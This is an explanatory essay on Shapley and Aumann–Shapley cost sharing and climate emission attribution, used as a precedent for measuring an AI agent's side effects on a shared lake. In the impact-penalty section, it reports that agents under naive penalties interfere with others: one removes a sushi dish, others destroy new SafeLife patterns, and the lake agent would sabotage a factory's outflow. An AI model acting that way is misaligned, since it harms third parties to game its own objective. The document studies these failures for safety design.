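# Aumann–Shapley cost sharing and emission attribution as a precedent for measuring an AI agent's impact

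## Why a jointly caused harm is hard to divide

Cost sharing is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to split a cost among the parties who jointly incur it. Emission attribution does the same for pollution. Climate scientists divide the world's warming among countries or companies, and air-quality modellers divide a city's ozone among the traffic, power stations and factories that produce it. This is hard because the damage from one party's emissions often depends on how much everyone else emits. Measuring each party's damage separately then gives amounts that do not add up to the total harm.

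AI researchers face this problem too, because an AI agent (software that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal) often works alongside people, companies and other agents. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team struggles to coordinate its work. Recording such side effects, or penalising the agent for them, requires measuring the agent's effect separately from everyone else's. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), attribution is a matter of record-keeping when there is only one agent, but with many agents, some outcomes have no single point of failure.

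### Three polluters, one lake

Take an invented lake. A factory releases 6 units of waste into it, a farm 3 units, and a plant run by an AI agent 1 unit. The damage is the total waste cubed, divided by 10:

D(w) = w³ / 10

When all three operate, the lake receives 10 units and the damage is 100. An effect function gives the total effect for any combination of contributions. Here it is a one-line formula, while in climate work it is a computer model of the climate. The factory, the farm and the plant are the actors, and an actor's share is the part of the 100 that a sharing rule assigns to it. A sharing rule has completeness if its shares add up exactly to the total effect.

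The obvious way to measure what an actor did is to remove it, keep the others as they were, and see how much the effect drops. This is called leave-one-out. Without the plant, the lake receives 9 units of waste and the damage falls from 100 to 72.9, so the plant's figure is 27.1. Leave-one-in is the effect when only that actor is present. If the plant's one unit is the only waste in the lake, the damage is 0.1.

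| Actor | Waste | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6 | 93.6 | 21.6 |
| Farm | 3 | 65.7 | 2.7 |
| AI plant | 1 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 10 | 186.4 | 24.4 |

The damage was 100. Leave-one-out assigns nearly twice that, and leave-one-in leaves three quarters of it with nobody.

Adding the waste one unit at a time shows why. The first unit does 0.1 of damage, the second 0.7, the third 1.9, and so on up to the tenth, which does 27.1. The marginal effect is the extra effect of one more small unit, given everything else, and in the lake it rises with each unit. Leave-one-out treats every actor as if it had come last. The plant is assigned the tenth unit, the farm the eighth to the tenth, and the factory the fifth to the tenth, so the most harmful unit is counted three times. Leave-one-in treats every actor as if it had come first, so all three figures include the nearly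 harmless first unit and omit the seventh to the tenth, which together do 78.4 of the damage.

Suppose instead that early waste killed most of the fish and later waste had little left to harm. If the damage were 100 × √(w/10), it would still be 100 at 10 units, but each extra unit would add less than the one before. Leave-one-out would then give 36.8, 16.3 and 5.1, a sum of only 58.2, because it would measure each actor's waste as the last to arrive, when it adds the least damage. Leave-one-in would sum to 163.9. Methane behaves roughly like this, because the heat it traps grows with the square root of its concentration in the air. *Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) found that removing groups of countries one at a time from a climate model left about 3 per cent of total warming unassigned.

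*Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) describes two phone apps that request the user's location at almost the same moment, so the phone switches on its GPS receiver only once. The receiver would still run if either app were removed, so leave-one-out assigns none of the receiver's battery drain to either app. When a harm occurs only if every actor takes part, leave-one-out instead assigns the whole harm to each of them.

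A regulator can use leave-one-out to find what the lake would gain if the plant closed and nothing else changed, and a planner can use leave-one-in to find what the plant would do to a clean lake. Neither measure shows how much of the 100 is due to the plant. Rescaling the figures to sum to 100 does not help much, because the plant's share is then 14.5 by one measure and 0.4 by the other. Splitting the damage by weight of waste would give 60, 30 and 10, which seems sensible here only because all three release the same substance. If the farm released fertiliser and the plant released warm water, there would be no common weight to use.

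### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule that does not require choosing who comes first and who comes last. *Introduction to the Shapley value* (2009) presents the original paper as a proposal for putting a number on the value of playing a game. Applied to a harm, the rule brings in the actors one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages each actor's additions over every possible order, of which there are six for three actors.

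| Order of arrival | Factory | Farm | AI plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, farm, plant | 21.6 | 51.3 | 27.1 |
| Factory, plant, farm | 21.6 | 65.7 | 12.7 |
| Farm, factory, plant | 70.2 | 2.7 | 27.1 |
| Farm, plant, factory | 93.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Plant, factory, farm | 34.2 | 65.7 | 0.1 |
| Plant, farm, factory | 93.6 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 |

Every row sums to 100, so the averages do too. The general formula for actor i is

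φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of actors, v(S) is the effect when only the group S is present, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. For the plant this gives ⅓ × 0.1 + ⅙ × 12.7 + ⅙ × 3.7 + ⅓ × 27.1 = 11.8.

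The case for this particular average rests on four axioms, conditions that one might want any division to meet. Completeness, which Balkanski and colleagues call balance, requires the shares to add up to the whole effect. Symmetry gives equal shares to two actors that add the same amount to every group of the others. Additivity says that if the effect is a sum of two effects, say dead fish plus the cost of treating drinking water, then an actor's share of the sum equals its share of the fish plus its share of the treatment cost. The last axiom gives zero to an actor that adds nothing to any group. Only the Shapley value meets all four. (Shapley's own list had three entries, as the article *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics sets it out, with one condition doing the work of both completeness and the zero share.)

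The lake example shows how such mild conditions leave only one answer. Multiplying out the cube splits the 100 into pieces. The actors' own waste, taken separately, accounts for 24.4. Another 48.6 arises only when the factory and the farm are both present, 12.6 requires the factory and the plant, 3.6 requires the farm and the plant, and 10.8 requires all three. By additivity, each piece can be divided separately. A joint piece vanishes if any of the actors it depends on leaves, so those actors are interchangeable within it and, by symmetry, split it equally. An actor that plays no part in a piece gets none of it. The plant's share is therefore 0.1 + 6.3 + 1.8 + 3.6, which is 11.8 again. Leave-one-in fails to total 100 because it omits the joint pieces, and leave-one-out fails because it counts each two-actor piece twice and the three-actor piece three times.

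A critic would object to the equal split because the factory releases six times as much waste as the plant, yet each carries half of the 12.6 that they cause together. In defence of the split, neither could have caused any of that 12.6 alone, and the factory already carries 21.6 for its own waste. Someone who finds this unpersuasive might prefer the Aumann–Shapley rule, which increases all the contributions together instead of adding each actor's whole contribution at once. The physics of the lake does not determine which rule is right. Wheatley accepts that the same is true of warming, that the best one can achieve is a method that reasonable parties would agree to, and that further moral judgements are needed to get from a causal share to a finding of responsibility.

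*Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues, 2022) applies a weighted form of the Shapley value to three tests that Amazon Music ran on its users at the same time. Together the tests cut the rate at which users clicked on content by 1.27 per cent. Measured separately, their effects were −1.33, −0.87 and −1.28 per cent, which add up to almost three times the actual loss, and none was statistically significant. The Shapley shares were −10.19, +7.93 and +0.99 per cent, which add up to −1.27. Only one test had a negative share, and the researchers suggested disabling it.

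That last step is doubtful. The test blamed for the loss did harm when it ran alone, in a small group of users, but the loss disappeared when the other two tests ran beside it, as they did for about two thirds of users. Predicting the effect of switching it off requires a leave-one-out comparison. A Shapley share also includes combinations that hardly ever occurred, so it is a poor guide to that decision even when it is a good way to divide the harm.

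The Shapley value is also hard to compute because it needs the effect for every possible group of actors, which means 8 evaluations for the lake and over a million for twenty actors. Balkanski and colleagues see a more basic obstacle, which is that nobody observes the cost of situations that never happened. The Shapley value is an average of changes in effect, so it can't be calculated without a trustworthy effect function.

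### An AI agent among other actors

Designers often train an agent by giving it a numerical reward for doing its task, and a reward for the task alone puts no value on anything else. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase because the vase is in its path. Nobody can list every possible vase in advance. One general remedy they discuss is an impact penalty, a cost built into the agent's objective to discourage it from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

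task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world is from some comparison state and β sets how heavily that distance counts. According to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, this form covers most of the proposals in the field.

The simplest comparison state is the world as it was when the agent started. Penalizing differences from that state works well when the agent is the only source of change, but when others also act, the agent is penalized for changes they cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer who will eat it, an irreversible change. An agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt, although it could reach its own goal in the same number of steps without touching it.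 In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of simulated worlds in which some patterns appear at random, agents trained with a simple penalty similarly destroyed new patterns, which brought the world closer to its initial state.

Suppose the penalty on the plant's agent equals the total damage to the lake since it was clean, which is 100. The penalty would fall to 72.9 if the agent stopped its own discharge and to 6.4 if it blocked the factory's outflow, so the agent would gain far more by sabotaging the factory than by stopping its own pollution.

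The natural repair, also discussed by Amodei and colleagues, is to compare the world with what it would have been had the agent stayed passive, so that only the changes attributable to the agent count. Under this leave-one-out measure, the plant's penalty becomes 27.1, and its agent no longer has a reason to sabotage the factory merely because the factory pollutes. But the penalty still depends on the neighbours. If the factory closed for unrelated reasons, the plant's penalty for the same unit of waste would be 3.7. And if separate AI agents also ran the factory and the farm, each under the same kind of penalty, the three penalties would total 186.4 for 100 of damage.

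Research on teams of learning agents uses the same subtraction for a different purpose. A difference reward is a learning signal that compares the group's result with the result had one agent been absent or acted by default:

difference reward of agent i = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, named an early form of the difference reward "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles the change in the group's result if the agent had never existed. If the group's result is the negative of the damage, the plant's difference reward is −27.1. These rewards do not need to add up to the group's result, because they are used to train agents. The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its reward raises the group's result by the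 same amount.

Difference rewards can work well for training. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained eight simulated firefighting agents and calculated each agent's difference reward by replaying each step of the fire with and without its efforts under identical random events. The burn score, which reflects how much of the map burns and for how long, was 26.6 per cent when every agent received the team's reward and 20.9 per cent with difference rewards. Under difference rewards, an agent earns nothing if it treats the same ground in the same way as a teammate. This usefully pushes crews to spread out during training, but it would be an absurd record of who held back the fire, because both crews get zero for a job that one of them had to do. Estimates are not a safe substitute for replay. When Moghaddasi checked four trained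 networks that predict the value of each agent's actions, the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay.

Recent work on teams of AI agents is split between the same two approaches. *Agents that Matter* (2026) treats attribution as a cooperative game in which every group of agents has a value. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) removes one agent at a time, which takes less compute than a Shapley-style division because it needs only a few counterfactual runs.

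Leave-one-out still requires deciding what "absent" means. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) replaces the agent's action with a default action and acknowledges that choosing the default can be problematic. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions. For the plant, the figure is 27.1 if the default is releasing nothing, but 14.3 if the default is releasing half a unit, perhaps because a permit allows it.

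## What to fix before dividing: the effect, the actors and the starting point

The lake example fixed the effect (damage), the actors (three polluters) and the starting point (clean water) in advance, so dividing the damage took only a formula. Climate scientists had to choose all three themselves. Much of their work on these choices began after 1997, when Brazil proposed dividing emission cuts among countries according to each one's contribution to past warming, and it shows how much each choice changes the result.

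In *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (2005), den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues used several simple climate models to divide the warming up to 2000 among four regions. They assigned about 40 per cent to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 24 per cent to Asia, 22 per cent to Africa and Latin America, and 14 per cent to Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. They then changed one setting at a time.

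| Setting | OECD (%) | Asia (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default: all main greenhouse gases, emissions since 1890 | 40 | 24 |
| Emissions since 1990 only | 34 | 32 |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels only | 61 | 10 |

The later start date lowers the OECD's share by 6 percentage points and raises Asia's by 8. Counting only fossil carbon dioxide raises the OECD's share by 21 points and lowers Asia's by 14. Asia's emissions have risen sharply since then, so these percentages are out of date, but the same changes shift the shares in the same directions in newer data.

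### Which change counts as the effect

Emissions raise the concentration of a gas in the air. The higher concentration increases radiative forcing, the extra energy that the atmosphere traps. Forcing warms the surface over decades, and the warming causes damage. Analysts can measure a country's contribution at any of these steps. People care most about damage, but most studies stop at temperature. Davies (2017), in *Simple climate change contribution measure ‘remains elusive’*, quotes the climate scientist Ragnhild Bieltvedt Skeie, who explains that sea level, extreme weather and damage costs may be more useful to policymakers but are much harder to calculate and attribute.

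The links also treat time differently. Cumulative emissions count every tonne ever released, with other gases converted into carbon dioxide by their global warming potential, which is the heat a tonne traps over 100 years compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The factor is 27 to 30 for methane and 273 for nitrous oxide. On this measure, a tonne of methane from 1900 counts as much as one from last year, although it left the air about a decade after its release. Temperature increase accounts for that decay. But the climate responds slowly, so temperature increase gives little weight to emissions from the most recent decade and understates the share of countries whose emissions have just grown. It also leaves out the warming still to come from gas already in the air. Adding up the temperature increase over future years would cover past emissions, their decay and their later effects, but it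 would take a longer calculation and require choosing how many future years to include.

The choice of indicator makes little difference for large groups of countries. In calculations from 2005, five indicators all put the industrialised countries' share at around 60 per cent and the developing countries' at around 40. Individual countries' shares can vary much more. Höhne, Blum and colleagues (2010), in *Contributions of individual countries’ emissions to climate change and their uncertainty*, compared cumulative emissions, temperature in 2005 and temperature in 2100 for 92 countries. The choice of indicator changed most countries' shares by around 10 per cent, and a few by up to a factor of 2. India's share was 1.4 times as large by cumulative emissions as by temperature in 2100, because much of what India emits is methane, which will have decayed by then. Russia's share was larger by temperature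 than by cumulative emissions, because its emissions peaked in the 1980s and had had time to take full effect.

The most recent comparison is *A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026). The 42 countries that the UN climate convention lists as developed, known as Annex I, produced 49 to 51 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions between 1850 and 2024 but caused 46 per cent of the resulting warming.

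For the lake, the effects one could measure include the amount of waste in the water and the damage it does. The plant's share of the waste is 10 per cent by leave-one-out, leave-one-in and the Shapley value, because units of waste add up, but the three methods give widely different shares of the damage. Whoever picks the indicator therefore also decides whether there is a joint effect to divide.

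The designer of an AI agent also has to decide how to count effects over time. Suppose the plant's agent empties a tank into the lake in the morning and pumps the waste back out in the evening. A log of actions, which works like cumulative emissions, records a discharge, but a comparison of the lake before and after shows no change. An impact penalty applied at every step falls between the two because it counts the waste for as long as it stays in the water, much like temperature added up over the years.

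### From when, and until when

Höhne and colleagues also varied the year from which they counted emissions. In their model, emissions since 1750 had warmed the planet by 1.36 °C by 2005, emissions since 1900 by 1.21 °C, since 1950 by 1.01 °C and since 1990 by 0.36 °C. The 1.36 °C figure is well above the measured warming of about 0.7 °C because the calculation leaves out pollutants that cool the planet. Starting in 1990 changes the shares by a factor of up to 2.2, and about 1.3 on average, and leaves 1 °C of warming unattributed. Tables of percentages don't show this unattributed warming, because the shares sum to 100 whatever the total.

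Beynon and colleagues found that moving the start year from 1850 to 1990 lowers Annex I countries' share of emissions from about half to between 36 and 39 per cent. The choice of year makes little difference before the 1950s but a large difference after the 1970s, because developing countries' emissions then grew so fast that 40 to 45 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850 date from after 1990.

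The usual argument for a late start date is that nobody can be culpable for harm they had no reason to expect, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published its first report in 1990. Beynon had earlier used 1979, when discussion of climate change at the UN General Assembly rose sharply. The argument for 1850 is that more than half of the emissions came before 1990, and carbon dioxide from that time still warms the planet. What a government knew in 1900 affects how much it is to blame, but not how much its coal emissions warmed the air. Höhne and colleagues separate causation from blame, using "contribution" for cause and effect and leaving "historical responsibility" to others. This seems better, because anyone can later discount a causal share for ignorance, whereas a late start date builds in the discount where few readers will notice it.

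The date at which warming is measured also matters. Emissions that had caused 1.21 °C of warming by 2005 would still account for 0.60 °C in 2100 if all emissions had stopped in 2005, and by then countries that emitted long-lived gases would be responsible for a larger share. *A future perspective of historical contributions to climate change* (2021) found that past emissions of these gases continue to affect contributions to future warming, and that they matter even more if the world cuts emissions sharply.

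Now suppose the factory released its first 4 units into the lake before anyone else arrived, and the authority starts counting only after that. It leaves out the 6.4 of damage already done and uses the Shapley value to divide the remaining 93.6.

| Actor | Counting from clean water | Counting after the factory's first 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | 55.8 | 31.4 |
| Farm | 32.4 | 46.2 |
| AI plant | 11.8 | 16.0 |
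| Total | 100 | 93.6 |

The factory's share falls by 24.4, although the total damage being divided falls by only 6.4. The other 18.0 moves to the farm and the plant. Neither has released more waste, but their waste now enters a lake that counts as already dirty, where each unit does more harm. When damage rises faster than waste, a later starting point therefore lowers an early polluter's share both by leaving out its early damage and by shifting some of the remaining damage to others.

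An obvious starting date for the plant's agent is the day the operator switches it on. If the neighbours' 9 units are already in the water that day, the effect to be divided is 27.1, and the plant is assigned all of it because it is the only actor. The opposite problem arises if the operator updates the software every month and opens a new record each time, because damage that builds up over a year would never appear in any version's account. An authority that cares about accumulation therefore needs a record that carries over between versions.

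### Which gases, and whether to count land

The choice of which gases and sources to count affects individual countries' shares more than any other. Höhne and colleagues found that leaving out land use, or gases other than carbon dioxide, changed the shares of about a third of the countries by factors of 5 to 90. Brazil's share changed by a factor of 5 and India's by a factor of 2, while the shares of countries that emit mostly fossil carbon dioxide changed far less. The total warming to be divided also changes, from 1.21 °C with everything included to 0.98 °C without land use and 0.64 °C with only carbon dioxide from energy and industry.

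Counting more than fossil carbon dioxide lowers rich countries' share of the warming, because they burned most of the early coal and oil, whereas clearing forest, raising cattle and growing rice account for much of what poorer countries emit. According to Davies, the Annex I countries caused 68 per cent of the warming between 1850 and 2012 if only fossil carbon dioxide is counted, and 54 per cent if methane and nitrous oxide are included.

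Skeie, Fuglestvedt and colleagues (2017) found in *Perspective Has a Strong Effect on the Calculation of Historical Contributions* that such choices change countries' ranking as well as their percentages. For emissions from 1851 to 2021, adding methane and nitrous oxide to carbon dioxide moves India from seventh place to fifth and puts China ahead of the European Union.

The standard national figures now come from the dataset in *National contributions to climate change due to historical emissions* (Jones et al., 2025), which has been extended to 2024 and covers carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide from fossil fuels and land use. As charted in Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on greenhouse gas emissions and their climate impacts*, the United States has contributed about 0.3 °C of warming since 1851, China 0.20 to 0.22 °C and Russia 0.10 to 0.12 °C. Brazil, India, Indonesia,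 Germany and the United Kingdom have each contributed roughly 0.04 to 0.09 °C.

The gap between the United States' and China's contributions to warming is wider when only carbon dioxide is counted. Carbon Brief's *World’s biggest historic polluter* (2026) counts 542 billion tonnes of it for the United States since 1850 and 336 billion for China. At the best estimate of 0.45 °C of warming per thousand billion tonnes, that is about 0.24 °C and 0.15 °C. The ratio is 1.6, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 when methane and nitrous oxide are included, because those gases make up a larger part of China's total.

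Analysts who leave out land use usually point to the quality of the data. Estimates of carbon dioxide emissions are uncertain by about 70 per cent either way for land use, against 8 per cent for fossil fuels and industry. There is also no settled definition of "human-caused" emissions from land. Beynon and colleagues report that average global emissions for 2014 to 2023 were 44.4, 54.5 or 56.4 billion tonnes a year under three conventions that differ on this definition and on which gases and sectors to include. But leaving out an uncertain quantity amounts to estimating it at zero. For Brazil, where land use accounts for about 85 per cent of the warming from carbon dioxide, zero is certainly wrong, and a rough figure with a wide range would mislead less.

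Burning coal also releases sulphur, which forms reflective particles that offset some of the warming. The dataset leaves these particles out. Including them would lower China's share, which would be physically correct, but it would be odd to reward a country for emitting particles that damage people's lungs.

Whoever keeps the account for the plant's agent has to draw up a similar list. The agent may release warm water as well as waste, draw down the lake in dry months, and crowd other users off a shared sensor network. A record that covers only what is easy to measure will favour agents whose side effects are hard to measure. The account keeper also has to decide how to treat benefits. If the agent's pumps add oxygen to the water and save some fish, counting that as a negative share lets the operator offset harm to one group with help to another. Listing benefits separately would keep both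 the harm and the help visible.

### Whose emissions they are

The emissions from making a tonne of steel can be attributed to different parties. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* sets out three options: the mine that dug the coal, the steelworks that burned it, or the buyer who used the steel. International convention counts emissions where the fuel is burned, so a country that exports coal does not count the emissions from burning it abroad. British climate law sets its targets on the same basis, although the government also publishes figures for the emissions from what British consumers buy. Accounting by fuel producer can attribute emissions to individual companies as well as countries.

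Drawing on earlier work by the news site Carbon Brief, Beynon and colleagues estimate that counting emissions by consumption instead of territory changes the figure for the developed countries as a group by at most 2 to 3 percentage points. They doubt that records from before 1990, when most of the data begin, would change much, because Britain, Germany and the United States were once large exporters of carbon-intensive goods.

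Attributing emissions to whoever was in charge produces a much larger shift for some countries. *Revealed* (Evans and Viisainen, 2023) assigned all carbon dioxide emitted under colonial rule to the ruling power, because it held the authority to decide. The United Kingdom's share of emissions since 1850 rose from 3.0 to 5.1 per cent, which moved it from eighth place to fourth, ahead of India. The Netherlands' share rose from 0.5 to 1.4 per cent, largely because of forest clearing in Indonesia. India's total fell by 15 per cent and Indonesia's by 24 per cent. Evans and Viisainen add that the right answer arguably lies somewhere between assigning the ruler all of these emissions and assigning it none. Beynon and colleagues found that the share of the Annex I group as a whole rose by only about 5 points, to 55 or 56 per cent, so the treatment of colonial emissions matters far more to particular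 pairs of countries than to the division between rich and poor.

Adjusting for population changes the list further. When Evans and Viisainen divided historical emissions, including those of colonies, by today's populations, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom ranked highest, at around 2,000 tonnes per person compared with 217 for China. Beynon and colleagues reject such figures as a measure of what countries owe. If a country of one million people and a country of one billion had the same emissions per person and so paid equal amounts, each person in the smaller country would pay a thousand times more. Ritchie, in *Who has contributed most to global warming?*, would rather make no adjustment than a bad one. Per-person figures are useful for judging fairness between people, but a country's contribution to warming depends on its total emissions.

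Authority is also the natural issue for the AI plant. The unit of waste exists because a company deployed the agent and the agent chose to discharge it. A customer's order may have prompted the agent, and a faulty sensor or another firm's scheduling software may have misled it. An account could list any or all of these as actors. The choice of actors affects even the plant's total share, as the Shapley value for the same ten units of waste shows.

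| How the account lists the actors | Plant's share |
|---|---|
| Factory, farm, plant | 11.8 |
| Factory and farm as one company, plant | 13.6 |
| Factory, farm, and the plant split into operator and AI agent | 16.3 (8.15 each) |
| Factory and plant, with the farm's 3 units treated as natural runoff that was there before | 15.4 |

The third row assumes that the plant releases nothing unless both the operator and the agent take part. Each then counts as a full partner in all joint damage, so together they receive a larger share than the plant did as a single actor. An operator could therefore lower its site's share by arguing that the agent is part of its equipment, while a neighbour could lower its own share by arguing that the agent is a separate actor. The same problem would arise with a thousand copies of one agent, which an account might list as one actor or as a thousand.

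For the last row, suppose that the 3 units came from soil washed in by rain, not from the farm. If nature is counted as an actor, it is assigned 32.4 of the damage, and nobody pays for that part. If the runoff belongs to the starting point, only the 2.7 of damage it would do alone is excluded, and the factory and the plant divide the remaining 97.3. Both methods are consistent. The second holds the polluters responsible for all the damage they add to a lake that already receives the runoff, and would suit an authority that thinks they should have known about it.

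### Scientific choices and political ones

Höhne and colleagues call a setting a "policy choice" if scientific arguments alone cannot determine its value. Den Elzen and colleagues classed the period, the mix of gases and the indicator as policy choices, and the emission records and the climate model as scientific. They found that the policy choices generally changed the shares more than the scientific factors did. Den Elzen, Schaeffer and Lucas (2005), in *Differentiating future commitments on the basis of countries' relative historical responsibility*, likewise found policy choices at least as influential as the scientific uncertainties. This is partly because a model that overestimates warming tends to do so for every country, which barely changes the percentages.

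The choice of model is arguably political too, so the sorting is less clear than it looks. Each further tonne of carbon dioxide traps a little less heat than the one before, so in a realistic model each emitter's effect depends on how much the others emit. Jones and colleagues use a simplified linear model, in which every tonne causes the same amount of warming, so the national figures add up to the global one without any sharing rule.

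If the lake's damage were linear, at 10 per unit of waste, ten units would still do 100 of damage, but the plant's share would be 10 instead of 11.8. Whether the linear or the cubic formula describes the lake is a scientific question, which a biologist could settle by checking whether nine units do 90 of damage or 72.9. But an authority could accept that answer and still charge the same for every unit, on the ground that no polluter should pay more because its neighbours pollute. That would be a political decision, even if the authority documented it as a simplification.

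Skeie and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct answer to how much each country has contributed, and that studies should publish a range of results across many choices. An online tool by Le Quéré and Jones, in *Attribution of Observed Global Warming to Countries*, partly does this by letting readers pick the gases, sources and period. Beynon and colleagues accept fewer of these choices. They think nobody can justify leaving out gases other than carbon dioxide, and that 1850 is the more appropriate start for assessing historical responsibility.

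Once temperature is the agreed effect, methane should be counted, because it warms the planet whatever anyone decides. The case for starting in 1850 is good for measuring causal contribution but weaker for assigning blame. No measurement could decide whether emissions belong to the country where they were released, the country that consumed the goods or the colonial power that ruled at the time, so each country's share is best reported as a range.

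With the Shapley value held fixed, the plant's share for the same unit of waste ranges from 10 to 27.1, depending on the choices above. If those choices are made after the damage is known, an operator can aim for the bottom of that range and a hostile neighbour for the top. The authority would do better to fix the effect, the list of actors and the starting date before the lake's AI agent begins work, and to publish how much the share would change under the main alternatives.

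## How the Aumann–Shapley rule divides an effect

Once the lake's authority has chosen the effect, the actors and the starting point, it needs a rule for dividing the 100 of damage. The Aumann–Shapley rule increases all the contributions in fixed proportions and assigns each actor the damage that its own waste adds during the increase. This gives the factory 60, the farm 30 and the plant 10, compared with 55.8, 32.4 and 11.8 under the Shapley value.

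### From a continuum of players to a telephone bill

Shapley's 1953 value applied to games with finitely many players. In 1974 Shapley and the mathematician Robert Aumann extended it to "non-atomic" games, which have a continuum of players, each too small to affect the result alone.

To illustrate the extension with the lake, suppose the account lists every unit of waste as a separate actor, so that there are ten equal actors instead of three unequal ones. By symmetry, the Shapley value assigns damage of 10 to each. Six of the units belong to the factory, three to the farm and one to the plant, so their shares of the damage are 60, 30 and 10.

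If the waste is cut into thousands of drops that arrive in random order, then when half of all the drops are in the lake, about half of the factory's, the farm's and the plant's drops are there. Orders in which all the factory's drops come first are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Each drop therefore joins a lake that looks like a scaled-down copy of the final one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) describes the same limit geometrically, as a random walk from the starting point to the actual contributions that stays closer to the straight line between them as its steps get smaller.

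The rule's first practical use was in telephone billing. In *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) derived rates for an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the cost from many small users. They treated the problem as a non-atomic game to find rates that were fair and covered the whole cost. Samet and Tauman (1982) report in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms* that Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone billing. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) later proposed the same kind of prices for dividing the cost of shipping cargo to several destinations.

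### The formula

Write x₁ to xₙ for the actors' contributions and f for the effect function. The share of actor i is

shareᵢ = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(t·x₁, …, t·xₙ) dt

Here t scales all the contributions together, from 0 at the starting point to 1 at their actual size. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the marginal effect of actor i's contribution, and the integral averages it from t = 0 to t = 1. Actor i's share is that average times the size of its contribution.

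At scale t the lake holds 10t units of waste, and damage rises by 3 × (10t)² / 10, or 30t², per additional unit. This marginal effect is zero in clean water, 7.5 at half scale and 30 at full scale, and it averages 10 over the whole path. The rule therefore assigns damage of 10 to each unit of waste, whoever released it.

The shares always add up because each small step along the path divides the whole increase in the effect among the actors. When the scale rises by dt, actor i's contribution grows by xᵢ dt, which increases the effect by xᵢ dt times actor i's marginal effect. Only the contributions change during the step, so these increases sum to the whole increase in the effect. Adding up the steps from 0 to 1 gives the effect at the actual contributions minus the effect at the starting point. This total includes damage that needs several actors at once, since each step divides that damage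 too.

The contributions do not need a common unit. If the farm releases fertiliser and the plant releases warm water, each marginal effect is damage per unit of that actor's own discharge, so multiplying it by the discharge gives an amount of damage.

The rule can give very different answers from an ordinary ledger. In a chapter of *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985), Mirman, Tauman and Zang describe a workshop that makes 40 units of product A and 200 units of product B. It has one cheap machine, which is available for 400 minutes a day. On that machine, a unit of A takes 1 minute and costs $1, and a unit of B takes 2 minutes and costs $3. On the other machines, a unit of A costs $10 and a unit of B costs $25. The cheapest plan uses all 400 minutes for B and makes all of A on the other machines, for a total of $1,000.

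As production grows from zero, both products fit on the cheap machine until they reach ten elevenths of full size. Until then, the marginal cost is $1 for A and $3 for B. Over the last eleventh, another unit of A costs $10, and another unit of B costs $21 because it pushes two units of A off the cheap machine. The average marginal costs along the path are $1.82 for A and $4.64 for B, so A's share is about $73 and B's about $927. Dividing the cost by invoice would assign $400 to A and $600 to B, even though A is expensive only because B occupies the cheap machine.

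The scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms is a similar case. If another team has to rent a room elsewhere, an expense log records the rent as that team's spending, while a rule based on marginal effects would assign part of it to the assistant's bookings.

The formula misses any cost that appears in full at the start of the path. Suppose the authority has to run a monitoring station costing 20 as soon as anyone discharges anything. The marginal effects along the path don't include that 20, so the shares still sum to 100 when the bill is 120. Mirman, Tauman and Zang describe an extension that divides such a fixed cost in proportion to the other shares, which here gives 72, 36 and 12. Thresholds further along the path raise related problems, because all the damage can then come from one short stretch.

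### The conditions that single it out

Many formulas produce shares that add up, so economists looked for conditions that only one of them could meet. Billera and Heath found such a set in *Allocation of Shared Costs* (1982), and Mirman and Tauman reached the same result independently. In the version that Samet and Tauman give, there are five conditions. Two of them, completeness and additivity, are also among the Shapley value's axioms. The other three are:

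- If larger contributions never reduce the cost, no share is negative.
- Measuring a contribution in kilograms instead of tonnes changes no share.
- If the cost depends only on the total of the contributions, every unit carries the same amount.

They illustrate the last condition with a firm that makes red and blue cars. If colour does not affect the cost of production, a red car and a blue car should have the same price.

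For the lake, the last condition and completeness are enough to determine the shares. The damage depends only on total waste, so the rule must assign 10 to each of the ten units. The other conditions are needed when the contributions affect the outcome in different ways.

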